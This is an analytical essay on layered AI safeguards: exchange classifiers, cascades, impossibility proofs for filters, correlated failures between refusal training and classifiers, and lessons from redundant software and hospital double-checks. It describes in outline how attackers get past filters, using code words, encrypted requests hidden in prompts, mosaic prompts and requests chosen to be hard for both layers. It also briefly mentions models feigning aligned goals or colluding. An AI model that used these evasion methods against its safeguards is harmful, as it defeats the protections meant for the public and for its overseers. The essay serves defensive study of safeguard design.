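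The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the older design, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and each discovery were independent, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about one time in four. Universal jailbreaks also took longer to find against the exchange classifier. Testers found one after 100 hours, compared with four against the older design after 27 hours on average.

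It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from reading the request and the answer together. The exchange classifier used a larger model than the older design used to check answers, which is why it took 50% more compute to run. A larger model might have caught more attacks even without seeing the request. There is still a strong reason to judge the two together, because when a request defines a code word, a classifier that reads only the answer has no access to the definition, however capable it is.

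### Making the classifier cheaper

To reduce the compute needed, Cunningham and colleagues put a small exchange classifier in front of a larger one. The small classifier checks every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 10%, to the larger one, which decides whether to block them. This arrangement, known as a cascade, used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier.

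A cascade has two classifiers, but it isn't a double barrier. It blocks an exchange only when both classifiers flag it:

$$P(\text{block}) = P(\text{small flags}) \times P(\text{large flags} \mid \text{small flags})$$

Anything the small classifier misses never reaches the large one, so the researchers set the small classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections. The second check reduces false refusals while using less compute.

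In the bounty programme, no single jailbreak got the cascade to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. According to a footnote, experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. When participants in a bounty programme find no universal jailbreak, that is therefore only weak evidence that attackers with more skill or better tools would also fail.

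The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe and combines the probe's score with that of a larger exchange classifier. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, even when the answers needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's. This is the best result of the four, but the final system received the fewest queries, and the comparison with the oldest design could again be due to chance.

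Anthropic ran the final system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment" from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic. The closer comparison is with the separate input and output classifiers in the newer study, which refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the drop is about a third. Anthropic describes an 87% drop by comparing the result with the original classifiers' 0.38%, but that figure came from a different test with only about 19 extra refusals. The clearest improvement is in compute, with the final system using about one-fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier.

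### How much does the trained disposition contribute?

The older design in this comparison guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues didn't think the difference in models affected the results much, because earlier work had shown that "classifier robustness is the primary determinant of overall system robustness". If so, the model's own refusals add little protection against a skilled attacker.

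Sharma and colleagues reran a random 10% of the prompts from the first bounty programme. With no safeguards, 16% succeeded. Refusal training reduced this to 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Refusal training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while the input classifier stopped about six in seven of those that remained.

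In the automated test, Claude on its own refused a similar share, 14%, of prompts that had all worked on a model without refusal training. But both tests used jailbreaks, which people design to get past a model's refusals, so the samples leave out most of the requests that refusals are good at stopping. The undisguised requests that Qi and colleagues used, for example, got no harmful answers from the chat version of Llama 2. When an ordinary person simply asks for something dangerous, the trained disposition prevents most of the harmful answers.

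The experiment also doesn't show how much refusal training adds once classifiers are in place. The researchers measured refusal training without classifiers and then added classifiers to a model that already refused, but they didn't test classifiers around a model that never refuses. If that system let through 0.6% of attacks, refusal training would add almost nothing to the combined system, which let through 0.5%. If it let through 4%, refusal training would be stopping seven out of eight attacks that the classifiers missed. The published figures don't rule out either possibility.

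The claim that classifiers matter most is therefore reasonable for determined attackers and models from 2024, but it leaves open how much a second layer adds. Suppose refusals stop one in eight attacks, whether or not the classifiers catch them. If the classifiers alone miss 1% of attacks, both layers together would miss about 0.88%, a very small gain. The real gain depends on how much the two layers' failures overlap.

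### Can any filter be perfect?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tried to prove in *LLM Censorship* that filters must fail. They started from Rice's theorem in computer science, which implies that no program can examine every other program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour is acceptable. Since language models can write programs, no filter can perfectly detect the harmful ones. The researchers acknowledged that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because real answers have a maximum length and real computers have limited memory.

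Their other main argument does cover answers of limited length. It assumes that a model can rewrite its answers in any code the user specifies, and that a harmful text remains harmful in code if the reader can decode it. For any harmless sentence, some code turns a harmful text into exactly that sentence, so a filter that checks only the answer can't determine whether the sentence is innocent. The filter would have to block every answer to be certain of blocking all harm.

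Anthropic's testers later exploited this weakness with code words far simpler than the arbitrary codes in the proof. Glukhov and colleagues also noted that the result doesn't cover filters that read the request and the answer together, or methods that use a model's internal activations. Anthropic's later systems use both approaches. The theory correctly identified a flaw in one design, and the exchange classifier is a sensible response to it.

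They also described a third problem, mosaic prompts, which better classifiers don't solve. A person can divide a harmful project into harmless pieces, ask for each in a separate conversation and assemble the results. No single conversation contains anything that a classifier should block, and a model that treats each conversation separately has no reason to refuse, so both layers fail. The attacker needs to know how the pieces fit together, which makes the method less useful to a beginner. Looking for patterns across a user's conversations is a more promising defence than checking each answer more strictly.

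### When the filter is weaker than the model

Even a filter that reads every request can fail if it has much less computing power than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved this with time-lock puzzles, which are calculations that take a long time however many computers work on them. A standard puzzle is to compute

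$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $r$ is a random number and $n$ is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square a number $t$ times, one after another. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request and uses the solution to such a puzzle as the key. The attacker then hides the encrypted request in the random word choices of a harmless-looking prompt. The model has enough time to recover the hidden data, solve the puzzle and read the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't do this, and it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

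The proof is correct under standard cryptographic assumptions. It shows that a model with this weakness could exist, but not that any commercial model can be attacked this way. Ball and colleagues built an artificial model designed to look for hidden puzzles. They acknowledged that its behaviour is contrived, but argued that artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. The proof concerns filters that see only the prompt. If the model answers the hidden request in plain English, an output classifier can still read the answer.

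The assumption about computing power is realistic for only some systems. The classifiers in Anthropic's prototype were as large as the model they guarded. Later ones were smaller, which takes less computation but is closer to the situation in the proof. Ball and colleagues argued that a filter as powerful as the model would be pointless, since developers could use the filter in place of the model and would still have to make it safe. This argument is less convincing, because a classifier has a much narrower task than a chatbot and doesn't have to obey the user, so it may be considerably easier to make safe even when the two are the same size.

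Ball and colleagues also proved a result about output filters, and this one applies even when the filter is more powerful than the model. It assumes instead that neither the model nor the filter can check whether an answer is harmful. In the proof, the harm depends on a hidden puzzle that no practical filter could solve. The closest real example might be a business plan whose damage becomes clear only after a company has followed it. Instructions for making a weapon differ because a beginner has to be able to understand them. If the user can read the answer without a secret key, a capable classifier should be able to read it too.

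### What the proofs leave open

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any possible text, and no algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the policy, then every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. These mistakes may matter little in practice, because they can all be on texts that almost never occur. For any particular pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks all harmful text and almost no harmless text, although there may be no general method for finding it.

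A low average error isn't much comfort when an attacker chooses the text, however. Amer and colleagues expressed this as a lower limit on the expected loss each time somebody uses the system:

$$\text{expected loss} \geq \alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of uses that come from an attacker, $\sigma$ is the chance that the attacker gets a harmful answer past the filter, and $\lambda$ is the least damage such an answer would do. The filter's accuracy on ordinary conversations doesn't appear in the formula. A classifier with a flag rate of 0.05% rarely interrupts its users, but you can measure $\sigma$ only by testing the classifier against attacks.

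Perfect enforcement is possible for some simpler rules. A program can always detect phrases on a fixed list of banned ones. A monitor that sees every action an AI agent attempts, and can stop each one, can also perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions. It can wait until the agent tries a banned action, so it doesn't need to predict what the agent will do. Waiting doesn't help when the harmful act is giving somebody information, because the monitor would then have to judge the text itself.

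Experiments have added little to the theory so far. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) put several kinds of filter around current models and gradually increased the number of queries each filter could make. The rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero, which they interpreted as support for a lasting minimum level of harm. But they used keywords to decide which answers were harmful. If this test wrongly labels some safe answers as harmful, the measured rate will stay above zero even with a perfect filter. Their filters also relied largely on keywords and other simple rules, so the experiment provides very little evidence about trained classifiers.

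Ball and colleagues drew a broader conclusion from their proofs, that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. This goes too far as a claim about all filters, because developers can give a filter more computing power or access to the model's activations. But it does identify an advantage of the trained disposition. A model that decodes a disguised request can refuse it, even if a weaker filter couldn't decode it. The model may still answer, as GPT-4 did when it gave harmful answers to encoded requests.

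## When do two layers protect better than one?

Suppose a model's trained disposition fails on 10% of harmful requests and an output classifier fails on 5%. These two rates don't determine the joint failure rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get past both.

To calculate it, let $A$ be 1 when the refusal fails on a request and 0 when it holds, and define $B$ in the same way for the classifier. The product $AB$ is 1 only when both fail, so the joint failure rate is the average of $AB$. That average equals the product of the two separate averages, $p_1p_2$, plus the covariance of $A$ and $B$, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Written with the correlation $r$, a covariance rescaled so that it can't exceed 1, the formula is

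$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If the failures are independent, $r$ is 0 and both layers fail on 0.5% of requests. If $r$ is 0.5, both fail on about 3.8%. In a working chatbot, the output classifier matters only when the model fails to refuse. At this correlation, it would miss about 38% of those cases, although its overall miss rate is 5%.

The joint failure rate can't exceed 5%, because the two layers can't both fail more often than the better one does. With these failure rates, $r$ reaches that ceiling at about 0.69, so a correlation of 0.5 is already most of the way there. Correlation also multiplies the joint failure rate by more when each layer rarely fails. If two layers each miss 1% of requests, both miss the same request 1 time in 10,000 when they are independent, but about 11 times in 10,000 when their correlation is only 0.1.

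### Hard requests make failures overlap

Two layers can fail together even if their developers never shared any data, code or ideas. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for computer programs. They imagined all the programs that people might write to one specification, and let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them that would fail on input $x$. Later researchers called this the difficulty of the input. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

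$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the value predicted under independence. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy to catch and 10% are hard, and each layer misses 1% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Each layer then misses 6.9% overall. Independence would predict a joint failure rate of 0.5%, but the true rate is

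$$0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.6^2 \approx 0.036$$

or 3.6%. The correlation works out at 0.49, even though neither layer influences the other. When one layer misses a request, the request is probably a hard one (87% of misses are), so the other layer has about a 52% chance of missing it too.

Nearly all the joint failures in this example come from the hard requests. If both developers eliminated their misses on easy requests, each layer's miss rate would fall from 6.9% to 6%, but the joint failure rate would still round to 3.6%. If just one of them halved its misses on hard requests, the joint rate would fall to 1.8%. A layer can therefore improve on a safety test made up mostly of easy requests while the joint failure rate barely changes.

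Eckhardt and Lee also modeled majority voting among several programs. They had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they assumed a plausible pattern. Under their model, voting among five programs would cut failures by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if the programs failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs instead of five.

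### Making the layers find different things hard

A refusal and a classifier differ more than two programs written to the same specification, and the request that troubles one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover programs written by deliberately different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate becomes

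$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If one layer tends to fail on the requests that the other handles well, the pair fails less often than it would if the layers failed independently.

The size of the effect depends on how many requests both layers find hard. In the table below, each layer still finds 10% of requests hard. It misses 60% of those and 1% of the rest, so its own miss rate is always 6.9%.

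| Share of all requests that both layers find hard | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10% (the same ones) | 3.6% |
| 5% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| None | 0.1% |

In the third row, the two layers fail independently. Layers that share half their hard requests fail together about four times as often as independent layers do.

This also means that a classifier with a worse benchmark score may be the better partner for a model. If the model from the example were paired with a classifier that misses 30% of requests, hard or easy, the joint failure rate would be 2.1%. With a classifier that misses only 6.9% but struggles with the same requests as the model, it would be 3.6%. The first classifier would be the worse choice only if it missed more than about 52% of requests. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, make the general point that designers have to trade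 the quality of each part against the difference between them, and usually lack the data to do it well.

Two layers could in theory fail together less often than they would by chance, but this may be rare. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation between failures in one set of experimental data. Littlewood and colleagues called that case rather contrived and saw no way to justify assuming such a correlation in a real application.

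### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate teams write the same program and a computer takes the majority answer. Engineers had hoped that the versions would fail independently, as the method assumes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

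Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

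Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Programs written at different universities failed in some of the same cases. One Virginia program failed in 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed in all of those and 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably have had none in common. The correlation between their failures is only about 0.59, yet a system that failed only when both programs did would still have failed in all 323 cases, the same as the Virginia program alone.

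About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Neither mistake came from the specification, but both were in places where people tend to go wrong.

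However, the same data show that redundancy still helped. According to the published counts, across the 162 possible pairs of a Virginia program and an Irvine one, both programs failed in an average of about 11 cases per million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been about 0.4. Adding a second program therefore cut failures by a factor of about 60, rather than the nearly 2,000 expected under independence.

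### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that it was a casual classroom exercise, with too little testing and too few rules for keeping programmers apart. In their own later study, pairs of programmers built flight-control software under a stricter process, and only one identical pair appeared among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted. They concluded that good practice could prevent most shared errors.

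Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because two different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input. They noted that the UCLA team had not published a statistical test of whether failures coincided. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A later NASA study used 20 programs from four universities and a development method closer to UCLA's. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The group that ran it included John Kelly, one of the critics.

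Knight and Leveson had the stronger case. Their critics could have been right that a stricter process reduces shared failures, but they hadn't measured it. But some readers drew too broad a conclusion from the experiment. Littlewood and colleagues note that people often cited it as a reason to avoid redundant software altogether, even though groups of three programs that voted were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some of those groups were still worse than some single programs, so the average doesn't guarantee that any particular combination is good.

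These numbers don't apply to language models, because the students' programs failed by accident on rare inputs, while people deliberately try to make safeguards fail. But as with those programs, a developer has to measure how much two layers' failures overlap, even if the teams that built them worked separately.

### When somebody is looking for the gap

In the models above, requests arrive by chance. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, asked what changes when an attacker chooses them. Their example was two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for signs of a break-in. The formula for the chance that both miss an attack is the same as Littlewood and Miller's, but the attacker controls how often each kind of attack occurs.

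In the example with easy and hard requests, an attacker who knows which requests are hard will send only those. Each layer then misses 60% of them, and 36% get past both, ten times the rate on the original mix. If every new attempt had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

In this attack the correlation between the two layers is zero, because every request is equally hard. A developer who tested both layers on difficult jailbreaks might therefore find that their failures were independent, even though both layers could still fail on most of the requests. A high correlation on ordinary traffic may only mean that the traffic mixes easy requests with hard ones. The correlation depends on both the layers and the test set, so a figure for $r$ means little without the failure rates and a description of the requests.

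Two layers protect better when they are deliberately designed to have different weaknesses. If no request is hard for both layers, the classifier misses only 1% of the requests that are hardest for the model, so an attacker who picks those gets past both layers 0.6% of the time. The attacker's best response is to invent a request that is hard for both, and the developer's test set may not contain one.

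Littlewood and Strigini describe three ways to keep parts of a system from failing together. Designers can isolate the parts from common influences ("separation"), make them work by different methods ("forced diversity"), or choose each part to be strongest where the other is weakest ("tailored diversity"). Realistically, separation can at best make the failures independent. OpenAI's practice of training its biology refusals separately from its classifiers is at least separation, but Eckhardt and Lee's result suggests that this won't produce independence by itself. Tailored diversity could do better than independence, but the developer would have to know which attacks each layer misses.

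For this reason, they recommend measuring detectors by type of attack instead of publishing one average. Such measurements give a limit on joint failure that holds whatever the correlation is:

$$P(\text{both miss}) \leq \sum_i P(C_i)\,\min(Q_{A|i},\, Q_{B|i})$$

Here $P(C_i)$ is the share of attacks of type $i$, and $Q_{A|i}$ and $Q_{B|i}$ are the two layers' miss rates on that type. On each type of attack, the pair does at least as well as the better layer. If the layers in the example have no hard requests in common, then for every type one of them misses only 1%, so the pair misses at most 1% whatever mix of those types the attacker sends. If the same requests are hard for both layers, the pair can miss up to 60% of them.

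A second layer can also make an attack harder, but this depends on the attack. Guessing the passwords to a group of servers takes far more effort than guessing one if each server has its own, but exploiting a software flaw they all share takes little more effort than exploiting it on one server. For a language model, the added effort depends on whether the work of getting past the refusal also helps the attacker get past the classifier.

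### Ten layers and seven alignment techniques

How much protection extra layers add depends on how correlated their failures are. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) imagine ten safety layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

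Real stacks probably fall between these extremes, and even a small shared weakness invalidates the first calculation. Suppose 1% of requests defeat every layer for a common reason, and the remaining failures are independent. Adding a second layer reduces the failure rate from 10% to 1.8%, and a third reduces it to 1.1%. The other seven layers together can remove only about 0.1 percentage points more, because the rate can't fall below 1%. In a case like this, the developer would do better to find the common cause than to add an eleventh layer.

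Dung and Mai considered seven techniques for making AI systems safe and asked which of seven conditions might defeat each one. The conditions included sudden jumps in capability, models that pretend to share human goals, and models that collude with each other. Three of the cheapest techniques, including training on human feedback and on AI feedback, were all vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. The most common weakness, found in every technique but one, was that a model might generalise dangerously from its safety training.

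They concluded that developers who rely on the standard techniques face more risk than the number of techniques suggests. The most promising affordable combination in their analysis paired debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, with methods that adjust a model's internal representations. The generalisation problem was the only one that clearly affected both.

The analysis is a useful list of things to check, but it is weak evidence about how often safeguards fail together. Dung and Mai reached their verdicts by argument, not experiment, and call them exploratory. Their text and summary table disagree in places. For instance, the text describes deception and collusion as risks for one technique, while the table marks it as free of both. Dung and Mai also assign no probability to a shared weakness, so two techniques might share five weaknesses and still rarely fail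 together.

Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring, so they don't compare trained dispositions with classifiers. Most of the techniques they examined shape how one model behaves. If a developer uses two of these on the same model, both influence a single disposition, and there is no second barrier to catch what the first misses. Dung and Mai regard monitoring as promising because it differs so much from the techniques they examined.

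### What a second layer is still worth

A second layer usually still helps when the two layers' failures are correlated. The gain disappears only if one layer fails on every request that the other misses, as with the pair of programs that failed together in the same 323 cases. Even when exactly the same requests were hard for both layers in the earlier example, adding the second cut failures from 6.9% to 3.6%. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment, conducted to commercial standards, in which a backup program masked about 70% of the main program's failures.

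A second layer also protects against the chance that a new classifier or round of safety training has turned out unusually badly, which a developer doesn't know in advance. Littlewood and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a second program only halves the average failure rate but makes the worst plausible outcome ten times better. This happens when good programs all fail on the same few inputs, while bad ones have extra faults that differ from one to the next. Something similar might be true of safeguards, and the better worst case would matter more than the better average to a company that releases one model to millions of people.

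Neither argument shows that a second layer is a better use of money than improving the first. Extra testing of a single layer tends to bring diminishing returns, but nobody can say in general which choice is better. Improving both layers may also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this tradeoff for programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the differences between them.

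Adding a second layer can also block more legitimate requests, because a harmless request is refused if either layer blocks the answer. If each layer wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests, the two together refuse 1% when their mistakes overlap completely and 2% when they never overlap. Developers therefore want the layers to miss different harmful requests but wrongly refuse the same harmless ones. Making the layers more different may help with the first aim but hurt the second.

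## What has medicine learned about latent errors and stacked checks?

The formulas for joint failure show how much protection is lost when two layers fail on the same cases, but they don't explain why the layers fail together. Accident researchers have studied real disasters to find the reasons. Medicine is a good field for testing their ideas because hospitals stack many checks and staff use them constantly. One 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney required nurses to double-check about 1,250 doses of medicine a day.

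### Active failures and latent conditions

The most influential theory came from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) contrasted two ways of explaining a medical mistake. Under the "person approach", a hospital blames the nurse or surgeon for carelessness and responds with retraining, discipline or another written procedure. Under the "system approach", it assumes that even the best people make mistakes and investigates why its defences didn't stop this one.

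Reason divided the causes of accidents into active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the patient or the machinery, and it usually weakens the defences only briefly. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators broke the plant's procedures and switched off one safety system after another. A latent condition is a weakness that results from an earlier decision by a designer, builder, manager or writer of procedures. It may lie unnoticed for years before it combines with an active failure. The original decision need not have been a mistake. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reports that Reason dropped the older term "latent error" for this reason, on the advice of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer.

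Latent conditions do damage in two ways. They create situations, such as understaffing and time pressure, in which people make mistakes, and they leave lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as unworkable procedures and alarms that nobody trusts. This matters to anyone who relies on several layers, because one decision can have both effects. When a hospital cuts its staff, tired nurses will probably make more mistakes, and fewer colleagues will be free to catch them.

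Reason compared latent conditions to germs that live in a body without yet causing illness. A complex system can contain more latent conditions than a simple one, so adding a safeguard can add new weaknesses. He still expected a simple system with poor defences to be more vulnerable than a complex system with good ones. Safety managers can look for latent conditions before anything goes wrong, whereas the exact form of the next active failure is hard to predict.

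The Swiss cheese model illustrates these ideas. Each defence is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice covers it. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment. Larouzee and Le Coze trace the picture to an evening in 1987, when Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub and Reason added the holes. Reason published a version in the 1990 book *Human Error*. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety official, later suggested comparing the layers to Swiss cheese, and the 2000 article presented the model to doctors.

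### What the picture leaves out

The most important criticism for layered safeguards comes from the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued that the Swiss cheese model treats barriers as independent and leaves it partly to chance whether their holes line up. If barriers were independent, each new one would multiply the protection, but Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs had already disproved the assumption of independence for software.

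The criticism is fair to the 2000 drawing but not to Reason's theory. The drawing shows no connections between the slices, so a reader could easily conclude that they fail separately. Reason's text, however, describes latent conditions that can affect several defences at once. A 1993 version of the diagram had a separate path from management decisions to the barriers. Reason added this path after studying reports on accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The reports showed that a disaster can happen without any active failure. Larouzee and Le Coze point out that the critics discuss only the 2000 version. That is also the version most people have seen.

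Other critics object to how the model represents time and cause. Erik Hollnagel classed it as a "complex linear" model, in which causes add up along a line instead of influencing each other. Sidney Dekker worried that it encourages managers to inspect each part of a system and neglect the whole. Safeguard's *Pure reason* says the picture shows little about how latent failures build up, although Reason once drew a small mouse nibbling at one of the layers.

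Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the model does consider the whole organisation, since it includes senior managers as well as bedside staff. They also value it as a picture that people in different jobs can use to discuss safety. Both points are reasonable, but their suggestion that some critics had commercial motives is less convincing, because a criticism can be correct whatever its author hopes to sell. They also report that Reason and Wreathall themselves ran a consulting company with clients such as British Airways.

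A more serious problem is that the model can explain any accident after it has happened. Reason accepted that no experiment could refute it and said it was never intended to be scientific in that sense. Provan and Rae, safety researchers at Griffith University, called this "the worst excuse possible" for an academic to give. Their criticism is fair, since a model that fits every accident can't predict how often one will occur. But researchers can test some of the theory's narrower claims, such as the claim that a second barrier stops mistakes that got past the first.

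People who use the Swiss cheese model may also mean different things by it. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people, mostly healthcare quality professionals, who said they knew the model well. On average they answered 15.3 of 23 questions correctly, compared with 11.5 expected from guessing. Only 31% recognised that an active error is one of the holes. Perneger recruited volunteers at a conference and online and used an untested questionnaire, so the exact percentages are not reliable.

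When Perneger asked respondents how to make the system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole but only 32% chose adding a slice. Perneger counted adding a slice as a correct answer. It is correct in the Swiss cheese model, but respondents may have had good reason to leave it out for a real hospital.

### How ten people missed the wrong patient

Chassin and Becher (2002), in *The Wrong Patient*, analysed a case in which an American teaching hospital performed a heart procedure on the wrong woman. "Joan Morris", aged 67, had just been treated for a swollen blood vessel in her brain and was due to go home. Because one phone call lacked detail, she took the place of "Jane Morrison", aged 77, who was waiting for an invasive test of her heart's electrical system. Both names are pseudonyms.

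At 6:15 in the morning, a nurse in the heart laboratory called Ms. Morrison's floor and asked for "patient Morrison". Somebody wrongly told the nurse that Ms. Morrison had moved to the oncology floor. Ms. Morris was on that floor, and the staff there said they had the patient. The hospital then had many chances to discover the mistake.

| Time | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6:30 | Ms. Morris's chart contained no order for the test, and she said that she knew nothing about it and didn't want it. | Her nurse assumed that somebody had arranged it, and told her she could refuse once she got to the laboratory. |
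| 6:45 | Ms. Morris told the senior heart doctor by phone that she felt unwell and was reluctant to go ahead. | The doctor had met Ms. Morrison the night before and was surprised, but ordered a drug for nausea and said the patient had agreed. |
| 7:00 | The chart had no consent form and little relevant information. | A more junior doctor discussed the test with Ms. Morris and had her sign a new form. |
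| 7:30 | A neurosurgery resident demanded to know why "my patient" was there. | A nurse explained that the test had already been postponed twice. The resident assumed that a senior colleague had ordered it. |
| 8:30 to 8:45 | Ms. Morrison's floor called to ask why nobody had sent for her. | A nurse told the floor to send her at 10. |
| 8:30 to 8:45 | The nurse in charge noticed that Joan Morris wasn't on the morning's list. | The junior doctor said, "This is our patient." The nurse assumed that somebody had added her late. |
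| 9:00 to 9:15 | A radiologist found Ms. Morris's room empty and called the laboratory. | The senior doctor replied that Jane Morrison was on the table. The nurse in charge corrected this, and the doctor looked at the chart. |

The doctors stopped about an hour into the procedure. Ms. Morris was in a stable condition and went home the next day.

Chassin and Becher counted at least 17 separate errors and concluded that none of them could have caused the accident alone. Many stemmed from the mistaken phone call, which gave the laboratory staff a false belief that they then passed to each other without the evidence behind it. They talked about "patient Morrison", "my patient" and "our patient", and the mistake was discovered only when two people compared full names.

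The hospital also had no standard procedure requiring somebody to match the patient to the schedule. Such a procedure could have prevented the accident at several points. The laboratory's computer couldn't do the matching either, because it wasn't connected to the main hospital system. These weaknesses existed before either woman arrived.

Chassin and Becher suspect another latent condition, a "culture of low expectations", in which the staff were so used to poor communication that its symptoms didn't alarm them. In that hospital, a missing order, an uninformed resident or a patient who didn't know about her own test probably meant that somebody had forgotten to pass on a message. This would explain why so many conscientious people dismissed so many different warnings. But they inferred this from the case, since nobody had measured what the staff expected.

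A case like this is good evidence of how checks can fail together, but it can't show how often they do. Investigators studied it because every early check had failed, and nobody writes an article about a case where a nurse catches the mistake by reading the patient's wristband. Chassin and Becher also warned about hindsight. They found 17 reports of invasive procedures on the wrong patient in a voluntary national database covering seven years. New York's compulsory system had 27 in less than four years, so the national figure was clearly far too low, and the true frequency was unknown.

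### Does a second nurse catch more mistakes?

Medication checks are easier to study because nurses give medicine often. In many hospitals, two nurses must verify certain drugs before a patient receives them. Koyama and colleagues reviewed the evidence for this practice in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019). They found 13 studies that measured either the effect on errors or how often nurses followed the rule. They rated only three as good, and only two of those compared error rates.

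One of the two studies took place in a Finnish hospital, where observers watched nurses give 1,058 doses. The odds of an error were 56% lower when two nurses checked. Double-checking wasn't assigned at random, so other differences between the doses may explain part of the gap. The other study was a randomised trial with 43 pairs of nurses and a simulated patient. The researchers planted two mistakes, a wrong dose and a wrong drug. In the double-checking group, 33% noticed the wrong dose and all noticed the wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% in the single-checking group. These differences are large, but the trial was too small to measure them precisely. The groups also handled different drugs. The double-checking group handled insulin, and nurses may be more careful with it whatever the rules require.

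A larger but weaker trial from 1992 gives an idea of how much a second check might add. It covered 129,234 doses on three wards for elderly patients. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. If that difference came entirely from the second check, the second nurse stopped about 29% of the errors that the first nurse missed. The researchers relied partly on voluntary reports, which miss many errors, and error rates fell on every ward during the trial.

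Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors or harm. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices defended the selective use of checks in which each nurse works independently, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. Both positions are consistent with the data. Only about 1% to 4% of medication errors cause harm, so a check could prevent a rare death without the effect showing up in studies of this size. That is a better argument for checking a few dangerous drugs than for checking everything.

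The Sydney children's hospital provided better data on double-checking in practice. In 2016, trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who didn't know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with the medical records. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses, but the nurses independently double-checked only 36 of those (1%). For 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning one nurse told the other at least some of what to expect. For the remaining 6.5%, the check was incomplete or absent.

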